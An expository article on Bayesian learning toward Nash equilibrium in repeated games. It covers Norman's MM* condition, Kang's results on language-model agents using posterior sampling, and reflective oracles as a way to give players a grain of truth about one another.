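Norman keeps Bayesian beliefs but asks for less learning. In Nachbar's argument, players must be able to predict any pair of strategies from the two classes, including pairs that no optimising players would choose. Norman requires only that they learn to predict the play that their approximate best responses actually generate. If the classes also contain those responses, the players eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium. (The convergence is in a weaker sense than Kalai and Lehrer's, which gives little weight to events in the distant future.)

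In Sandroni's coordination game, two players earn 2 each for top and left, 1 each for bottom and right, and nothing otherwise. The evil twin of "always top" is "always right", which leaves both players with nothing. If player 2 is optimising and can see what player 1 is doing, player 2 will not play right forever, so player 1 does not need to be able to predict "always right".

Norman also proves a positive result for games in which players do well only if they choose the same action. Suppose each player knows that the other remembers at most k rounds, for some large k, and initially considers all such strategies equally likely. The players can randomise until they match and then repeat that action. In histories where they never match, the best response might need more than k rounds of memory, but such histories have probability zero. The proof depends on the known memory limit and fails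 if the opponent's memory could be arbitrarily long.

The conflict returns in games where the evil twin benefits from its behaviour, a class Norman calls MM\*. Suppose a player commits to a fixed action and the opponent plays a best response to it, choosing the one worst for the player if there are several. A game is MM\* if, for both players, the highest payoff the player can get this way is below the minmax payoff.

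In matching pennies, player 2's best response to any fixed action by player 1 makes player 1 lose and get 0, which is less than the minmax payoff of 1/2. The same holds for player 2, so the game is MM\*. In the coordination game, the best response to top is left, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2. This exceeds the minmax payoff of 2/3, so the game is not MM\*, although it is in Nachbar's wider class MM.

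| Game | Fixed action, worst case | Fixed action, opponent best-responds | Minmax payoff | MM | MM\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | yes | yes |
| Coordination game | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | yes | no |

Norman proves that the conflict remains in MM\* games if players are impatient enough. In all of Nachbar's MM games, it remains at any level of patience if every nearly optimal pair of strategies in the classes gives every action positive probability after every history. Outside MM\*, learning is possible but not guaranteed, because the players still need suitable beliefs.

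### Language models as players

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies this line of work to language models that act for people in online markets. It proves that certain agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium without special training for strategic games. The proof assumes that they update their beliefs in a Bayesian way, that these beliefs contain a grain of truth, and that the game is not MM\*.

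If players optimise exactly and their beliefs contain a grain of truth, the 1993 theorem needs no restriction on the game. Excluding MM\* games mainly removes cases in which the grain of truth assumption would be hardest to justify. The paper does not explain how independently developed agents would come to have a grain of truth about each other, so it does not solve the problem Nachbar raised.

The new part is how the agents choose. Language models pick their outputs partly at random, and Kang cites experiments in which they do not maximise expected payoff. The theorem therefore replaces the exact best response with *posterior sampling*, in which an agent draws one hypothesis about the opponent from its current beliefs and responds optimally to it.

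We can see how much payoff this loses in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, where a player gives g_0 probability 3/4 and tit-for-tat probability 1/4. The best plan, worth 14.575, is to defect once and see what the opponent did. A player who draws a new hypothesis every round defects at first with probability 3/4 and cooperates with probability 1/4. After one round the player knows which strategy the opponent follows and responds correctly. This is worth about 14.49 on average, so sampling loses less than 0.1. In general, the loss shrinks as the plausible hypotheses agree more about what will happen.

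Kang extends the theorem to agents who do not know their own payoffs and see only noisy rewards. These agents also sample a hypothesis about their payoffs, which makes them explore. The gambler in the earlier example gave the better slot machine a 1/20 chance of paying 1. An exact optimiser with that belief would never try the machine, but a sampler would try it in about one round out of 20 until learning what it paid.

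Kang also considers agents that predict only the opponent's next action and respond to that. These agents can reach an equilibrium of the one-round game, but they are unlikely to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments.

The experiments use Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open reasoning model, with three decision rules. The first is the model's ordinary behaviour. The second is SCoT, a prompting method in which the model predicts the opponent's next action and then acts. The third is posterior sampling over the opponent's full strategy. Under each rule, the model plays against a copy of itself in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about marketing promotions.

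Kang reports that the simulations confirm the theory's predictions. Predicting only the next action is often enough to reach some equilibrium of the one-round game, but equilibria that depend on future play require reasoning about full strategies. The same difference appears when the model has to learn its payoffs from noisy rewards. The underlying model is the same throughout, so the comparison is good evidence that the decision rule matters.

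It is weaker evidence about the grain of truth, because a model playing against its own copy faces an opponent with the same training and way of reasoning, and so is especially likely to have considered the strategy that opponent uses. Two models from different companies, or a model and a person, would provide a harder test. No finite experiment can confirm eventual convergence, because the theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes. Matching pennies would also be a useful test, since the theorem excludes it and a predictable player loses that game to an opponent who plays well.

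## The case that reflective oracles supply a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues gave every player the same idealised device, a reflective oracle, to keep best responses inside the class that the players' beliefs cover. Jan Leike was then at the Australian National University, and Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They wanted a theory of agents that can reason about other agents as powerful as themselves.

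Hutter's AIXI, the best-known model of an ideal agent, gives positive probability to every environment that a computer program could produce. But AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world with a second AIXI in it.

A more powerful device, the *halting oracle*, does not help either. It determines whether any ordinary program will ever finish, so an agent with one can predict every ordinary program. But as MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains, the agent cannot predict another agent that also has a halting oracle, because the other agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite.

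### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A query consists of a program, an input and a probability p, and the question is whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. The program may toss coins and query the same oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the true probability is above p and always answers no if it is below p. If the two are equal, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

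A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. If the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, the program would output 1 with probability 0.3. That is below 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer no every time.

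The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes with probability exactly 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, the borderline case in which the oracle may randomise.

Matching pennies has the same structure, and its only stable behaviour is also a coin toss. Wyeth and colleagues show that one oracle can be consistent for all programs at once by using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. John Nash used the original theorem to prove that equilibria exist.

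Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5. Wyeth and colleagues require the answers to switch from yes to no at a single cutoff in between, say 0.4. For anyone who relies on the oracle, the program then behaves as if it output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6.

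A program can find such a cutoff by asking first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow it down to within about 1/1000.

### Approximating an oracle

The original existence proof gave no method for finding an oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is *limit computable*, which means an ordinary program can produce successive guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when the guesses are close.

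Their program lists all possible queries and builds larger and larger tables of answers. The table at stage k contains an answer probability for each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). To test the table, the program runs every machine mentioned in those queries for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and rejects the table if the results contradict one of its answers. If a table passes, the program tries to extend it to one more query with finer rounding. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries another table.

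This search never runs out of tables, because a true reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every test. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program can backtrack to any stage only finitely often, and the answers converge. But a wrong table may pass the tests for a very long time before it fails one.

An ordinary program cannot compute a reflective oracle to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, a second program could estimate the probability that the oracle answers yes to the question about this second program's output, then output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The second program would never randomise, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and the program would make that answer false.

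### A class that contains its own best responses

The new class consists of all the strategies that can be carried out by a program that can toss coins and query one fixed reflective oracle. Each program takes the history so far as input and outputs the next action. If a program never finishes, the oracle's cutoffs supply the missing probabilities, so every program defines a complete strategy. The class contains tit-for-tat, all the g_t, and every other strategy that an ordinary computer could follow.

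We also need a belief that covers the whole class. We can number the programs and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The player updates these weights by Bayes' rule and uses them to average the programs' action probabilities, which gives the forecast. An ordinary program could not compute this average, because it could not determine which of the listed programs ever produce an output. With the oracle, a program can look up each probability and add enough terms to reach any accuracy. The forecast is therefore itself a strategy in the class.

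The twentieth program has a weight of about one in a million, so the belief assigns every event at least about a millionth of the probability that this program assigns it. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to weights that a program can only approximate from below. Such weights are common in theories that favour simple hypotheses.

To respond to this belief, a player has to compare the values of its actions. A program can estimate these values by looking far enough ahead. With δ = 0.9, everything after the next 44 rounds accounts for less than 1% of the total possible payoff. But if two actions are exactly tied, a program that refines its estimates until one looks clearly better will never stop.

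Leike and colleagues solve this with a single query. In matching pennies, scale the values so that they lie between 0 and 1, and write a program that outputs 1 with probability

1/2 + (value of heads − value of tails)/2.

If heads is worth 0.62 and tails 0.60, this probability is 0.51. The player asks the oracle whether it exceeds 1/2, and shows heads after a yes and tails after a no. If one side is better, the oracle's answer always leads the player to choose it. If the sides are equal, the answer may be random, but either choice is optimal. With more than two actions, the player compares them in pairs.

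A program that queries the oracle carries out this best response, so the response belongs to the class, and the other players' beliefs already gave it positive probability. The players also avoid an endless regress because they query the oracle instead of simulating each other.

The method produces an equilibrium immediately if the players know each other's programs. Each program can query the oracle about the others and choose an optimal action. Leike and colleagues show that the result is a Nash equilibrium in which players would respond optimally even after histories that never occur.

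### The missing proof for known repeated games

MIRI announced the 2016 paper as the solution to a longstanding open problem. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later concluded that the paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem.

The 2016 paper builds a class of environments, each combining the game with all the other players, and concentrates on games the players do not know. For known repeated games, Leike and colleagues said the 1993 theorem immediately gives convergence, but they did not construct the class of strategies or prove that the theorem's condition holds. They also said every player must know that the others are Bayesian, but this requirement turned out to be unnecessary.

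The 2025 paper gives the construction and the proof. Suppose that payoffs are computable, that players know their own payoffs and see all actions, and that each player's belief about every opponent covers the whole class. Each player's best response is then in the class, so absolute continuity holds, and by Theorem 2 of the 1993 paper the players eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium.

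In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads or tails with roughly equal probability each round. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best response that does not randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle, which may answer at random when heads and tails are equally good.

### How the class avoids the impossibility results

Nachbar proved that four conditions on beliefs and strategies cannot all hold in games like matching pennies. The new class of strategies meets three of them. Players learn to predict every strategy in the class, and the class contains their best responses and every variant that a program could make of its strategies, such as one that swaps heads and tails. It must therefore violate the fourth condition, purity, which requires the class to contain a deterministic version of every randomising strategy in it.

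Wyeth and colleagues give an example of a strategy with no such version. In round t, the strategy queries the oracle about what program number t would do after the current history, and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class has some number, say 500, and in round 500 the example strategy never takes the action that program 500 takes. So no deterministic strategy in the class can always choose actions that the example strategy might take.

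The example strategy also has a number. In the round with that number, it queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite of the answer, so the oracle must answer at random, as it did for the self-contradicting program.

This also shows where Nachbar's proof stops working. The proof relies on the evil twin of a deterministic best response. Deterministic best responses still exist, but Leike and colleagues note that they are typically not in the class. Their evil twins need not be in the class either, so players need not be able to predict them. An opponent can query the oracle about a player's randomising best response, but because the oracle randomises independently each time, the opponent learns only the probabilities, not the action.

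Foster and Young's argument relies on drawing payoffs from a continuous distribution, which gives exact indifference probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem covers only countably many games, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. Because the oracle fills in the outputs of programs that never finish, it can also adjust the players' forecasts until two actions are exactly equal in value.

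In the earlier example, player 2 is indifferent only if player 1 shows heads with probability 1/2.01, or about 0.4975. Suppose programs that finish have 90% of the weight in player 2's belief and predict heads with probability 0.5 on average. The overall forecast can then be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, depending on how the oracle fills in the other 10%, which belongs to programs that don't finish. If the oracle gives heads a probability of about 0.475 in the programs that don't finish, player 2 is indifferent.

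Foster and Young's theorem remains true for payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution. Wyeth and colleagues' result covers computable payoffs, meaning any that someone could write into a program, but the chance of drawing such payoffs from a continuous distribution is zero.

### Games that the players do not know

Most of the 2016 paper concerns players who do not know the rules of the game, or even that other players exist. In this setting, a grain of truth is not enough for Bayesian players to reach equilibrium, because they may expect exploration to be too harmful to try.

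Leike and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Player 1, who wants the sides to match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails forever. Player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two rounds out of three, but could win all of them by always showing heads. Player 2 could also win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads.

Neither player deviates from its plan, because each thinks that deviating would very probably lead to a payoff of zero forever. Suppose δ = 0.9 and player 2 gives this outcome a probability of 0.9. Deviating is then worth at most 0.1 × 10 = 1 to player 2, even if it would otherwise win every later round. Continuing is worth at least 2.99 once player 2 has learned player 1's pattern. Since neither player deviates, neither sees any evidence against its belief, just as the gambler never learned what the second slot machine paid. Players who knew the game would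 know that tossing a coin always wins half the rounds on average.

*Thompson sampling* solves this problem by making players explore. Like Kang's posterior sampling, it has the player draw a hypothesis and act on it, but each hypothesis describes the player's whole environment. The player keeps each hypothesis it draws for enough rounds to cover most of the discounted future, then draws again. With δ = 0.9, the next 29 rounds cover 95% of that future. The required share rises towards 100% over time, so the player keeps later hypotheses for longer.

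In the example, a player that gives the disaster a probability of 0.9 draws a hypothesis without the disaster about one time in ten. When it does, it departs from its plan, finds that payoffs do not fall to zero forever, and can rule the disaster out.

Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over the new class of environments, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1. The game need not be repeated, and players need not see each other's actions. The strategies are also limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues add that the players' initial weights must sum to 1 and that a program with the oracle must be able to compute them. Otherwise, drawing a hypothesis might never finish.

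This exploration can greatly reduce a player's payoffs. If departing from a plan led to zero payoffs forever, a Thompson sampler with these beliefs would eventually depart anyway. This does not count as a failure under the theorem, because the standard is only the best that players can still achieve after what has already happened. As in the 1993 theorem, players may also stay wrong about histories that never arise.

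None of these results ensures cooperation, because players with a grain of truth can still converge to mutual defection. In a single round, two copies of the same program both defect, because each treats the other's action as independent of its own.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct agents that also predict their own actions. These agents can therefore treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Two identical agents of this kind can both cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium.

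### One oracle for everyone

The most serious objection is that all the players must use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers about the same programs.

Sandroni's coordination game illustrates the problem. Both players get 2 if they play top and left, 1 if they play bottom and right, and nothing otherwise. Suppose player 1 asks the oracle whether player 2 will play left with probability greater than 1/3, and plays top if the answer is yes and bottom if it is no. Player 2 uses the corresponding rule. One consistent oracle answers yes to both players, who then play top and left. Another answers no to both, and they play bottom and right. A third answers yes to each with probability 1/3, which gives the equilibrium in which both players randomise.

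If player 1 uses the first oracle and player 2 uses the second, they play top and right and earn nothing. Each oracle is consistent on its own, but each player has predicted the other's move incorrectly. Giving everyone the same oracle therefore determines in advance which equilibrium they will play in a game like this. Real players would have to settle on one some other way, such as by negotiating or following a convention.

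Players in a repeated game could sometimes recover from such a mismatch. Wyeth and colleagues argue that convergence should still hold if the true environment does not use the oracle, as long as its behaviour is in the class. For instance, playing right forever is in the class because an ordinary program can do it, so if player 2 did this, player 1 could learn it and switch to bottom. But a player who reasons with a different oracle might follow a strategy outside player 1's class, and then a grain of truth is not guaranteed.

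Programs with one reflective oracle cannot, in general, even approximately carry out everything that programs with another can. If they could, the objection would be much weaker. Wyeth and colleagues note that any strategy, however complicated, is computable with some reflective oracle, but that each oracle gives only a countable class of strategies. These classes all contain the ordinary computable strategies, but whether they share any others is an open question.

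Wyeth and colleagues concede that a shared oracle is hard to justify for players in general. They find it more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, and suggest more speculatively that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

Practical agents would also need much faster approximations. Extending one table of answers from nine queries to ten requires checking up to about 20 million candidates, and useful predictions would need far more than ten queries. Faster approximations would probably not be unique either, so agents built by different people could still disagree about what each would do.

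It is also unclear whether reflective oracles help with anything except other agents. They resolve the circularity that arises when agents predict each other, but an agent may also need to deal with many systems that are too complex for it to simulate and don't involve this circularity, such as the weather. One might expect the ability to predict equally powerful opponents to be part of a more general ability to cope with such complex systems.
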